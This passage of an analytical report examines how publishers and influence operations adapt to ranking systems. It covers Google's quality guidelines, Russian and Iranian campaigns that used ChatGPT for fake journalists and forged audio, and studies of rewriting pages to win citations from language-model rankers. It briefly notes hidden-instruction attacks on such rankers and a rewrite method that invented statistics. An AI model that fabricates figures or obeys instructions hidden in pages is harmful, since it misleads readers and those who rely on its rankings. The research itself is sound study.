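The leaked documents are only part of the record. Frances Haugen, a former employee, chose and copied more than 1,300 documents, and many reporters worked from redacted versions. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that Gizmodo later published. The list includes one on the parties' response to the 2018 change, but only parts 2, 4 and 5 of a series of notes revisiting the MSI metric. The journalist Ingram quotes a critic's complaint that one news article relied on a slide title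 and two quotations from an unreleased 40-slide deck. Employees worried about the ranking may also have written more about it than satisfied ones.

The documents are nevertheless good evidence that Facebook's researchers believed the ranking rewarded hostility, and that several political parties told them so before the issue became a public scandal. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but admitting to Facebook that most of their posts were negative also made them look bad. Some producers probably turned more negative because of the change, but how many did, and by how much, is still unknown.

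Researchers could learn more about Poland, at least, by coding the tone of every party's posts, on both official and unofficial pages, for each month from 2017 to 2019. Comparing these with the same parties' Twitter posts from those months would help separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of Polish politics.

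## How did websites respond when search engines ranked for quality?

Facebook didn't publish the points behind its 2018 ranking, so publishers had to work out what it rewarded from their own traffic. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) gives websites much more information, with 182 pages on what makes a web page good or bad. Google wrote the guidelines for its raters, contractors who judge samples of its search results, but site owners read them too. Early editions leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and Google released the full text in 2015, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026).

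### How ratings reach the ranking

The main construct in the guidelines is trust, meaning how accurate, honest, safe and reliable a page is. Three other qualities support it: first-hand experience of the topic, expertise, and authoritativeness, or being known as a go-to source. Google calls the set E-E-A-T. Raters weigh E-E-A-T together with the site's reputation and the quality of the main content, then grade the page from Lowest to Highest. They are stricter about "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health, finance and voting. They separately grade how well the page answers the search.

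Rijo explains that Google employs about 16,000 raters through outside companies and pools their grades into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Raters also compare search results with and without a proposed ranking change, which they did in nearly 125,000 experiments in 2023. Pandu Nayak, then a Google vice president, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. So sites could probably game the rankings for a whole specialist topic without visibly changing the score.

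No single rating can move a page up or down. Google (2019) said that it didn't use rater data directly in its ranking algorithms, and it compared the ratings to restaurant feedback cards. But according to court records, ratings also help train ranking systems, and Google now tells raters that their work supplies examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

A marker can therefore affect ranking even on pages that no rater has seen. Suppose engineers test a change that happens to favour pages with author biographies. If raters prefer the new results, partly because they have learned to look for biographies, Google may adopt the change. Every site with biographies then benefits, including those that added them only recently.

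### What site owners took from the guidelines

Google tells raters to look for evidence of trustworthiness in what a site and its authors say about themselves, what independent sources say about them, and the page itself. Raters might start with an "About us" page or an author's profile, then look for news articles, awards or recommendations from experts. For professional authors, degrees, citations and employment history can all count. If a site's account of itself conflicts with reputable independent sources, raters should believe the independent sources.

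A site owner can write an author biography in an afternoon, but earning recommendations from experts may take years. Consultants have also made the guidelines easier to act on. Shepard's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* turns them into a form with which site owners can grade their own pages.

Google rewrote much of its guidelines around expertise, authoritativeness and trust in July 2018, and weeks later a ranking update sharply changed the positions of health and medical sites. Editions of the guidelines from those years called for medical advice to be edited, reviewed and updated regularly. Many health sites now name a doctor who reviewed each article and give the date of the review. The doctor may have checked the article carefully or only skimmed it for a fee.

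Google has since told its raters to give the Lowest grade to sites with invented author profiles or false medical credentials. The instruction doesn't cover sites that credit a real doctor who barely read the article.

Dates are even easier to change. Google (2019) told publishers not to "freshen" pages without adding new information. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Only Update The Date When Significantly Updating The Content* (2022) described sites turning their 2022 editions into 2023 editions with minor tweaks. Yoast, which makes a popular search optimisation plugin, says in *Don't relabel your old content as new; it's a lousy SEO tactic* that it removed a feature for putting the current month or year in page titles, partly to discourage this practice.

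Lancheres (2026), in *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date*, tried to measure the practice. The study compared 89 pages from Google's first page of results, all claiming an update within the past year, with archived copies from before the update:

| Share of sentences that changed | Pages |
|---|---|
| Under 2 percent | 41 (46%) |
| 2 to 10 percent | 13 (15%) |
| Over 10 percent | 35 (39%) |

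Seven of the nine health pages fell into the lowest group. Lancheres presents the 46 percent as a minimum, because any edits made between the archived copy and the claimed update count as changes. However, the method does not count changes to short table cells or to numbers in otherwise unchanged sentences, so a savings guide could update all its interest rates and still count as unchanged. The study's most striking example is a savings guide that showed five different update dates in three months. Lancheres's company also sells a tool for refreshing pages.

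The study found no relationship between a page's position and the age of the date Google displayed (a rank correlation of 0.02). It only covered pages on the first page of results, so a newer date might still help a page reach the first page. But many sites may be supplying dates that don't help their ranking.

Some producers have damaged their own archives because of such beliefs. In 2023 the technology site CNET deleted thousands of old articles. According to an internal memo obtained by Gizmodo, this would signal to Google that the site was fresh. In October of that year, Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said that age alone doesn't make content unhelpful, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2023).

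### Content farms and scores for whole sites

By 2010, companies known as content farms were commissioning huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for. Demand Media, the best known, typically paid its freelancers about $15 an article.

Google responded in February 2011 with an update called Panda. Two senior engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told Wired that the company had asked raters whether they would give a site their credit card number, or give their children medicine it prescribed. Google then built a classifier to reproduce their judgements. Jia's team later used much the same approach for antidemocratic attitudes.

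By Google's count, the update noticeably affected 11.8 percent of searches in the United States. Several large content farms lost much of their traffic. The percentage doesn't measure how much the rankings improved.

Google also warned that poor pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest. HubPages, which published articles by thousands of amateur writers, responded by giving each author a separate subdomain, so that bad articles would no longer lower the ranking of good ones. It said some authors' traffic then recovered. The articles hadn't changed, but readers may still have benefited, because the new arrangement let Google distinguish careful authors from careless ones.

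Google used another site-wide score in its "helpful content" system, launched in August 2022. Google aimed it at sites that summarised other people's work mainly to attract visitors from search engines. If a machine-learning model found a lot of unhelpful content on a site, all of its pages became less likely to rank well, and recovery could take months. In March 2024 Google made the system part of its main ranking. It later reported that search results contained 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content after that month's changes. But Google didn't publish the data behind the figure, so nobody outside the company could check it.

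Some small publishers said these changes had hurt honest sites. HouseFresh, which tests air purifiers, reported losing most of its search traffic while large publishers ranked highly with recommendations that it said showed little sign of testing. HouseFresh had an obvious commercial interest, but its complaint fits the theory that ranking by reputation is harder on careful producers who are not yet well known.

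### Renting and buying reputations

A post in a feed usually stops attracting readers within days, but a website's reputation can help everything it publishes for years. The owner of a trusted site therefore has a lot to lose by cheating, but can also rent out or sell that reputation.

Renting usually means publishing another company's pages on a trusted site. Examples in the guidelines include a medical site with an advertising page about the "best casinos" and a news site with coupons supplied by an outside service. Other operators buy expired domains, such as the former address of an elementary school, and fill them with casino content.

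In March 2024, Google announced policies against both practices and against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages that add little for readers, whether people or software write them. Google's staff began penalising rented sections by hand that May.

The first version of the rental policy exempted content produced under the host site's close oversight, but sites could show oversight through a contract. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) ended the exemption in November. Google had reviewed licensing deals, partial ownership and other arrangements, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the content's purpose. It also said it doesn't take a site's claims about how it produced its content at face value.

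The stricter policy also affected ordinary work. Late in 2024, Forbes stopped using freelancers for some of its product reviews and blamed Google's policy, The Verge reported. In December Google explained that freelance content is allowed unless the site is also trying to exploit its reputation to rank higher. The rule therefore depends on the publisher's motive, which outsiders have to infer. Google's guidelines allow a newspaper to publish coupons it gets directly from shops, but not coupons from an outside service if the main reason for publishing them is the newspaper's reputation.

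Google also warned against the response that had worked for HubPages, saying sites that move penalised content to another subdomain may appear to be evading the policy and face broader penalties.

Google began enforcing the policy against German sites in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025). It is less clear how much of the enforcement is automated. PPC Land says automatic detection developed over the two years after manual enforcement began, while KampaignLab's *Site Reputation Abuse* (2026) disputes the common claim that enforcement became algorithmic in 2025. If Google still relies on manual penalties, the policy affects only the sites its staff have reviewed.

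Publishers complained to the European Commission that the policy reduced their advertising income. Medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Google made a partial concession. According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), these penalties have not affected results for searches made from the European Economic Area (EEA) since August 30, 2026. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that the section ranks independently over time.

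Suppose a ranking adds a page's quality to its site's reputation. A specialist coupon site gets 7 for quality and 2 for reputation, a total of 9. A newspaper's rented coupon page gets 4 for quality and 8 for reputation, so it ranks higher with 12. If Google treats the rented section as a new site with a reputation of 2, the page's total falls to 6 and the specialist ranks first. A rented page with a quality of 8 would still beat the specialist, with a total of 10. A penalty might remove both rented pages, including the one that serves readers better. Treating the section as a separate site removes the benefit of renting a reputation without requiring anyone to prove a motive.

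Researchers could also use the European exception to compare search quality, by searching for the same terms from inside and outside the EEA and asking people to rate the results without knowing which region each set came from. If sites start renting out sections aimed only at European readers, that would suggest the penalties had been deterring them elsewhere.

### An industry that studies the ranking

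A publisher who wants more information than Google's guidelines provide can hire a search engine optimisation (SEO) consultant who compares hundreds of sites, or subscribe to software that tracks the publisher's position for thousands of searches. Consultants don't know Google's ranking rule either, but they can learn about it much faster than one publisher could.

They also have to sell advice with little information. According to Dias (2026), in *Date*, Google provides only a start time and a scope for its broad "core updates", and everything else people read about them comes from outside the company. In *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'*, Haynes (2026) took Google's October 2026 edits to its advice for site owners as a sign that a significant core update was coming.

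The new text shifted attention from authors' credentials to the content itself. As Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, it tells site owners that crediting other sources doesn't replace original work, and that raters look for effort, originality, skill and accuracy, a list Schwartz abbreviates as EOT/SA. An author's biography won't supply any of these qualities. But a ranking system still needs indicators of effort, and consultants will look for those next.

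Google has also tried to reduce the industry's influence. In June 2026 it published guidance on judging SEO tools and advice, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. In November it opened a hub that brings together information about its ranking systems and ways to give feedback (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents*).

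### Did search results get better?

The best-known independent study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year, ending in 2023. Most of the results contained affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews across the web had them. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised, have more affiliate links and show signs of lower text quality. Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, but the effects were often temporary.

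Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews and didn't reflect its overall search quality. It also pointed out that, in the study's own data, Google had improved over the year and done better than its competitors. Both points are fair. Measures of text quality are also imperfect, since simple writing can make a review more useful. And because the study compared pages that ranked well with pages that didn't, it can't show how many sites had changed their writing to rank higher. It does show that in 2022 and 2023, a lot of content designed mainly to earn commissions still ranked well in commercially valuable searches.

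A later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), covered a wider range of searches and found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in Google's results. The paper cautioned that averages can hide changes for particular searches. The study also rated whole domains, so if a trusted newspaper rents out a section to a casino marketer, the casino pages get the newspaper's rating. The study could therefore have missed any progress Google made against such pages.

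More recent figures come mostly from the SEO industry. SEOteric's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* reports an analysis of 100,000 search terms by SE Ranking, which sells rank-tracking software. During the update, 16.7 percent of pages that had been in the top ten fell below position 100, compared with 9.2 percent in an ordinary five-day period. The consultancy GSQi describes one affected site that stopped ranking for more than 200,000 searches. The site covered a sensitive "Your Money or Your Life" topic and had mass-produced pages for several countries, partly with AI.

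The GSQi case suggests that the update affected at least some of its intended targets, but SE Ranking's figures don't show whether better pages replaced the ones that dropped. The data may also be unreliable. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that Google has been sending altered results to suspected rank trackers since September. One tracker found altered results in 8 percent of its pages, and another company dated the problem to late summer, which could overlap with the August update. If the reports are right, Google has made it harder for the industry to learn what raises a page's ranking, and independent researchers who collect search results automatically could face the same problem.

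## How do influence operations imitate credibility and civility?

A government or another client covers an influence operation's costs, so the operation doesn't have to earn them back, unlike a casino marketer who rents space on a trusted website. It can buy markers of quality that would never pay for themselves, without changing its message.

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimates that the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm working for the Kremlin, spent at least $338,000 on Facebook advertisements in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the firm in July 2023. The advertisements brought about 123,000 clicks at roughly $2.75 each, which is more than most websites funded by advertising could afford to pay for a visit.

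Some operations borrow credibility from real or invented institutions. Others build an audience with harmless posts before using it, or state hostile and false claims politely. Many combine these methods. In the documented cases, the operators were trying to convince editors, readers and moderators, and there is no sign that any of them had a construct score in mind. But many of the markers they used could also raise one.

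### Borrowed credibility

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was original research they had done in good faith, so a rater who judged that research to be careful might well have been right.

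*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the same operators faked audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another fake clip, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

In one hoax, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from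 entering the country.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched long articles about the US-Iran war to editors under their names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles with these bylines, including republished copies, in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, as did the batches of social media comments the operation wrote in English and Persian.

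One of the seven also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Anyone can sign up to write there, and staff don't review posts before they appear. A ranking that scores whole sites would give those posts the same credit as the staff's reporting. Rented coupon pages ranked on a newspaper's reputation because of the same weakness, but the operators got their space by deception.

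A second Russian front, the International Burke Institute, republished scholars' work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's site came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong authors. The site attributed a paper on migration governance to an Australian professor of food science. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The institute's social media posts usually got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

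The Social Design Agency went further and copied whole news sites, in a campaign researchers call Doppelgänger. In Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation*, Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied leaked files from the agency, explains that a cloned page looked exactly like one from the Washington Post or Germany's Bild but had a slightly different web address. It held one planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. The German Federal Foreign Office found hundreds of thousands of fake accounts on X promoting the campaign in German. The Social Design Agency also invented news sites for particular groups, such as farm workers in Texas and Jewish Americans, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024).

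A cloned news site can copy a newspaper's logo, layout and reporters' names, but not its web address. A ranking model that reads only the page might promote a story planted on the clone, but one that checks the exact address against a list of reliable outlets wouldn't.

Rid points out that Soviet operations mainly tried to trick journalists, because a story planted in a real newspaper reached that newspaper's readers. The Social Design Agency instead imitated journalists and had to find its own readers, and Rid calls its reach tiny compared with that of real outlets. The Iranian operation went back to the older method. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, gave the likely reason in an earlier interview carried by LAist. He said that AI helps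 operators produce content, but they still struggle to put it in front of people in a way that seems credible.

### Building an audience first

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company whose staff posed as ordinary Americans online, put much of its effort into posts with no obvious political message. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the IRA cites an employee whose quota for a shift was five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts. Another recalled writing about cakes and music, with an occasional political post.

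The IRA's "Army of Jesus" Facebook page had more than 216,000 followers when Facebook took it down. The Committee reproduces six of its posts from the two weeks before the 2016 election. Five are devotional, such as a reminder that Jesus will always be by your side. The other claims, in capital letters, that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The Committee calls posts like this "payload content".

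Twenty of these pages drew more than 99 percent of all engagement with the IRA on Facebook, including 39 million likes and 31 million shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New report on Russian disinformation, prepared for the Senate* (2018). Facebook told Congress that the campaign had reached 126 million people on its site, though that figure may include people who only scrolled past a single post.

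*Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) also describes the IRA's output as a mixture of inflammatory articles and apolitical, informative and local news items. About 7 percent of the IRA's Facebook posts named Clinton or Donald Trump. The Committee found that most IRA content, including posts that named neither candidate, quietly encouraged discontent and contempt for others.

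The IRA built its following under engagement-based ranking, but a feed that rewarded warmth or respect might have helped it more. Suppose a page attracts 20,000 followers with friendly posts, and half of those followers see each political post, for 10,000 readers. Under a construct-based ranking that promotes the friendly posts and demotes the political ones, the page might attract 30,000 followers, of whom 40 percent see each political post, for 12,000 readers. The operation's political posts would then reach more people even though the ranking treated every post as its designers intended.

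### Hostility without rude words

A former IRA employee said that staff learned to avoid crude and offensive language because it would put off typical readers. Bouchaud and colleagues likewise list indirect, "soft-sell" language among the changes in Doppelgänger's tactics, although many of its advertisements had been openly inflammatory.

*ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic language in French, names two kinds of polite hostility. "Deceptive benevolence" expresses a hateful idea in polite, rational or kindly terms. "Pseudo-rational manipulation" uses the appearance of scientific or logical rigour to make a toxic position seem normal.

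A commenter might write, "I respect my neighbours who vote for the other party, and I'd love to understand them better. But should people who think like that be allowed to count ballots?" The comment contains no insult for a toxicity classifier to detect. It expresses respect and asks a question, so it may also gain points for two of Jigsaw's bridging attributes. Yet it suggests keeping people out of election work because of how they vote. A ranking that subtracts points for toxicity and adds points for bridging attributes could both fail to penalize the comment and reward it.

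*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research in which standard toxicity classifiers did worse on implicit hate, which relies on hints and stereotypes, than on explicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) says that platforms' methods against explicit hate are often ineffective when the writer uses sarcasm or metaphor instead of profanity.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* also divides implicit hate into types that pose different problems for detection. Simple classifiers can handle phrases whose hateful meaning has become widely known. Other posts make sense only to a reader who knows certain facts, and a model that reasons without those facts often makes them up. Looking up background information can cause the model to miss the sarcasm in posts that depend on context.

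General language models may do better because they can be asked about the attitude behind a post as well as its wording, as in the yes-or-no AAPA questions. However, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* reviews research in which GPT-4o frequently misread metaphorical hate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Most of this work concerns hatred of social groups, so it is only indirect evidence about polite attacks on political opponents or on elections.

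The share of hostile posts that a classifier detects depends on how many of them are polite. Suppose a feed has 100 hostile posts, 80 rude and 20 polite, and a classifier detects 90 percent of the rude ones and 30 percent of the polite ones, for a total of 72 + 6 = 78. If the people who wrote 40 of the rude posts then switch to polite wording, the same classifier finds only 36 + 18 = 54. Researchers who had tested it on the first set of posts would expect it to miss 22 percent of hostile posts, but it now misses 46 percent.

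This shift may already have happened in some places. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that implicit toxicity is especially common in communities that have learned to avoid moderation while staying hostile, so it used a classifier trained on implicit hate.

Unlike the clip about water in La Paz, the fake audio of the Ukrainian consul contains an insult, but it is attributed to the operation's supposed victim. Someone who shares the clip can therefore condemn the consul's words in civil language. *ToxiFrench* separates quoting offensive speech from endorsing it, and a good classifier should do the same, or it would penalize honest reporting. But that classifier will also let the forgery through unless something else checks whether the recording is real.

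### What one post can't show

A score can be accurate for every post and still fail to detect an influence operation, because it measures only the text. The deception may lie in who wrote the posts, how many accounts the same operator controls, or what comes next.

| Material | What a score could correctly find | What was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly article on the Burke Institute's site | Careful research | The named author and the institute |
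| Article about the war by an invented journalist | Fluent, detailed argument | The author's identity and purpose |
| Devotional post by the Army of Jesus | A friendly religious message | The page's owner and its plans for the audience |
| Civil comment about electricity prices | An ordinary political opinion | The operator behind the comments |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026. A group of accounts, probably in China, had used ChatGPT to generate comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it depends on data centres, but it acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. Many Americans could have written the same comments sincerely.

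Suppose 40 residents discuss a planned data centre, and 10 of them oppose it. An influence operation then posts 30 polite comments against it, each from a different account. Opponents now appear to make up 57 percent of commenters (40 of 70) instead of 25 percent. All 30 comments may deserve good scores for civility and reasoning. The false impression comes from the number of supposed residents, so it can't be seen in any single comment.

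Operations that work through a sequence of posts cause similar difficulties. The post about Clinton and the Pledge of Allegiance might show only one or two of the eight AAPA factors, below the threshold of four used in the experiment on X. Averaging scores across a page's posts could make it even harder to detect. Even if that post scored 6, the average would be 1 if the five devotional posts scored 0.

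*Engaging with others*, a study of the IRA's English-language Twitter accounts, found that the accounts' interactions with outsiders went through three phases and were key to introducing new troll accounts. A friendly reply to a stranger could therefore help the operation even if it had no political content. Platforms can look for such patterns across accounts, but a construct score for a single text doesn't reflect them.

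### How much do these operations achieve?

Most of the operations OpenAI tracks have little impact. OpenAI rates them from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, developed at the Brookings Institution, which describes how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Johnson reports that few get above 2. The Burke Institute campaign got a low 3, the Iranian one a 4, and the operation behind the Social Research Center a 5.

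Imitating a trusted organisation doesn't guarantee an audience. The operation Secondary Infektion forged material from Greenpeace, the Committee to Protect Journalists and other organisations. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that almost none of these forgeries had a measurable impact. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reports that some operations that relied mainly on mass-produced, provocative AI content also got minimal engagement.

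Influence operations can reach people without persuading them. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) cites a survey of 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users that found no evidence that the IRA had changed their opinions or votes. The paper's own study covered more users over a longer period and found that they behaved differently after contact with IRA accounts, but other events could explain the change.

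Operators also have reasons to exaggerate their impact. Rid argues that the Social Design Agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. One of the agency's files listed 163 press reports about its work, and in an internal promotional video it boasted of being exposed. Pamment and Tsurtsumia, in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, conclude from more than 3,000 leaked documents that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency used countermeasures to strengthen its position. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they hadn't caused. Campbell's law seems to apply inside propaganda agencies as well, because a contractor judged by press coverage will collect it whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

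The record may also understate what a skilled operation can do. OpenAI can report only on operations that used its tools and got caught, and careless ones are probably easier to catch. More importantly for construct-based ranking, many operations failed because they couldn't reach an audience. A feed that promotes civil, well-argued posts from unknown accounts could give them one. It would also demote the crude, repetitive material that fills many campaigns, so the benefit would go mainly to operators who can write well.

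Forcing those operators to be civil might still limit the damage. Some trolling works by making a conversation unbearable. Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician, told the New Yorker that the aim of Russian disinformation was "to make it so stinky that normal people won't want to touch it". The Senate report also cites a 2015 analysis by Finland's public broadcaster, which found that many Finns had withdrawn from online discussions because they saw no point in fighting masses of aggressive comments. An operation that has to sound respectful to reach a wide audience can't easily drive people away like this, and the readers who stay can answer it.

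Ranking by civility does much less to limit an operation that wants people to believe something false. The clip about La Paz would be no less alarming with a polite caption, which could also make the claim more believable. A penalty on hostility may therefore push operators from harassment towards deception. That change could be an improvement for a forum whose members are leaving because of abuse, but make things worse in a city where people are deciding whether to stockpile water.

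## What happens when texts are rewritten to please a language-model ranker?

AI search is the closest available test of how producers might respond to construct scores. When someone asks ChatGPT or Google's Gemini a question, the system can search the web and use a language model to select which pages to cite. That model is a language-model ranker, meaning a large language model that scores or orders content, as GPT-4 did for Jia and colleagues. Because many producers also write with language models, researchers can simulate the whole competition for citations. They can also compare each rewritten text with its original and have its quality assessed separately, which was not possible for Polish parties on Facebook. The main limitation is that these rankers score content for relevance and usefulness, which are quite different from partisan animosity or respect.

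### Adding quotations and statistics

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice of rewriting pages for AI search "generative engine optimisation". They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer with citations. Then they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and measured how much of the answer cited that page, giving earlier sentences more weight.

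An unchanged page got 19.3 percent of the answer on this measure. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2 percent. That relative gain of 41 percent is the main source of the often-repeated claim that optimisation can raise visibility by up to 40 percent. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2 percent and adding citations raised it to 24.6 percent, while stuffing the page with words from the question lowered it to 17.7 percent. In one example, the visibility of a page about Swiss chocolate more than doubled when the rewrite credited a consumption figure to a survey.

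*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on about 1,900 queries in six domains and found that they mostly didn't work. The study measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, the gain was statistically significant in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain, all of them in product recommendations. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was significant in none. With GPT-4o-mini, adding citations moved a page by 0.15 places or less in either direction, and adding statistics moved pages on debate questions down by 0.8 places. Putting a page first in the material the model read moved it up by 0.7 to 2.8 places, depending on the domain.

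Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any sooner. Their argument that the earlier paper's position-adjusted figures support their own view is less convincing, because those figures rose as well. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes *GEO* for giving no confidence intervals for its gains. In the 2026 paper's own measurements of a website's share of citations in one commercial system, intervals were commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide.

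In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the two sets of results are compatible. The most reliable ways to get cited were to address the question directly and to appear early in the material the model reads. In one experiment with conflicting sources, models strongly favoured pages that matched the question, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone.

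Position may matter less for construct scores. Piccardi and colleagues had a model answer questions about each post separately, so no post could benefit from being read first. Producers who want a better AAPA score have to change the wording, and the weak results in *C-SEO Bench* may understate how much this could help them.

### Learning from the rankings

Most of those methods apply a fixed recipe, but a producer can also keep revising a text until it ranks higher. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, CORE, on real web pages. They invented 80 brands and gave each six products with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One of each brand's products had a plain description and reviews made from templates, and the other five had rewrites by different methods.

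CORE's version ranked first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. CORE had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its text, but not Grok's or Gemini's. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models trained to write text that one ranker preferred also did well with other rankers. The six products were equally good, so CORE's rewriting helped shoppers only to the extent that it made the description clearer.

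The results also depended on the ranker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same texts but no web access, usually ranked CORE's version last and most often ranked the plain original first. Even on ChatGPT, reversing the order of the links raised CORE's share of first places from 74 to 94 percent.

Another of the five methods added statistics, and its instructions allowed hypothetical data. All 80 of its descriptions contained numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". On ChatGPT, these versions had an average rank of 3.2 out of 6, compared with 5.3 for the originals. The invented numbers may not explain the whole improvement, since a method that added no unsupported numbers also beat the originals, with an average rank of 4.1.

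Producers can also attack a language-model ranker by hiding instructions to it in a page.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

These experiments show whether a rewrite can win, but a platform also needs to know what happens after many producers have rewritten their texts many times. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this with documents from *C-SEO Bench*. They took 20 queries in each of six domains, with 5 to 10 competing documents per query, and repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

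1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in different orders, and the researchers averaged the results.
2. **Find the winners' features.** A statistical model compared the top 10 percent of documents with the rest on 25 features, including word count, number of paragraphs, citations and similarity to the query. It picked the five features that best predicted winning and set the winners' average on each as a target.
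3. **Rewrite.** Each losing document had on average a 2 in 7 chance of a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini then moved it towards the targets, with instructions to preserve its facts and invent nothing.
4. **Evaluate.** Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models came from different companies, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own writing. Gao and colleagues also checked that rank was related to visibility. When the ranker wrote answers with citations, a document it cited had ranked above one it didn't cite about 85 percent of the time.

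Their main result is the correlation, measured by Spearman's rho, between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score. A rho of 0 means no relationship.

| Domain | Link at start | Link after 20 rounds | Change | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | .110 | .063 | −.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | .129 | .062 | −.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
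| Books | .022 | .004 | −.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | .202 | .095 | −.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | .164 | .060 | −.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | .104 | .039 | −.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The link between looking like a winner and quality was weak from the start, and it weakened further in every domain. On average it fell by .068, from .12 to .05, but it was still positive at the end.

Average quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debate, and fell slightly in the other three domains. Books had the largest fall in quality but the smallest fall in the link, so neither can be used to measure the other. This pattern resembles the example of the 200 posts, where a marker lost its meaning while quality stayed the same.

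### How strong is the evidence?

The fall was uneven. In news, the link was stronger at round 15 (.191) than at the start, so the simulation would have shown an improvement if it had stopped five rounds earlier. In retail, the link nearly vanished by round 5 before partly recovering.

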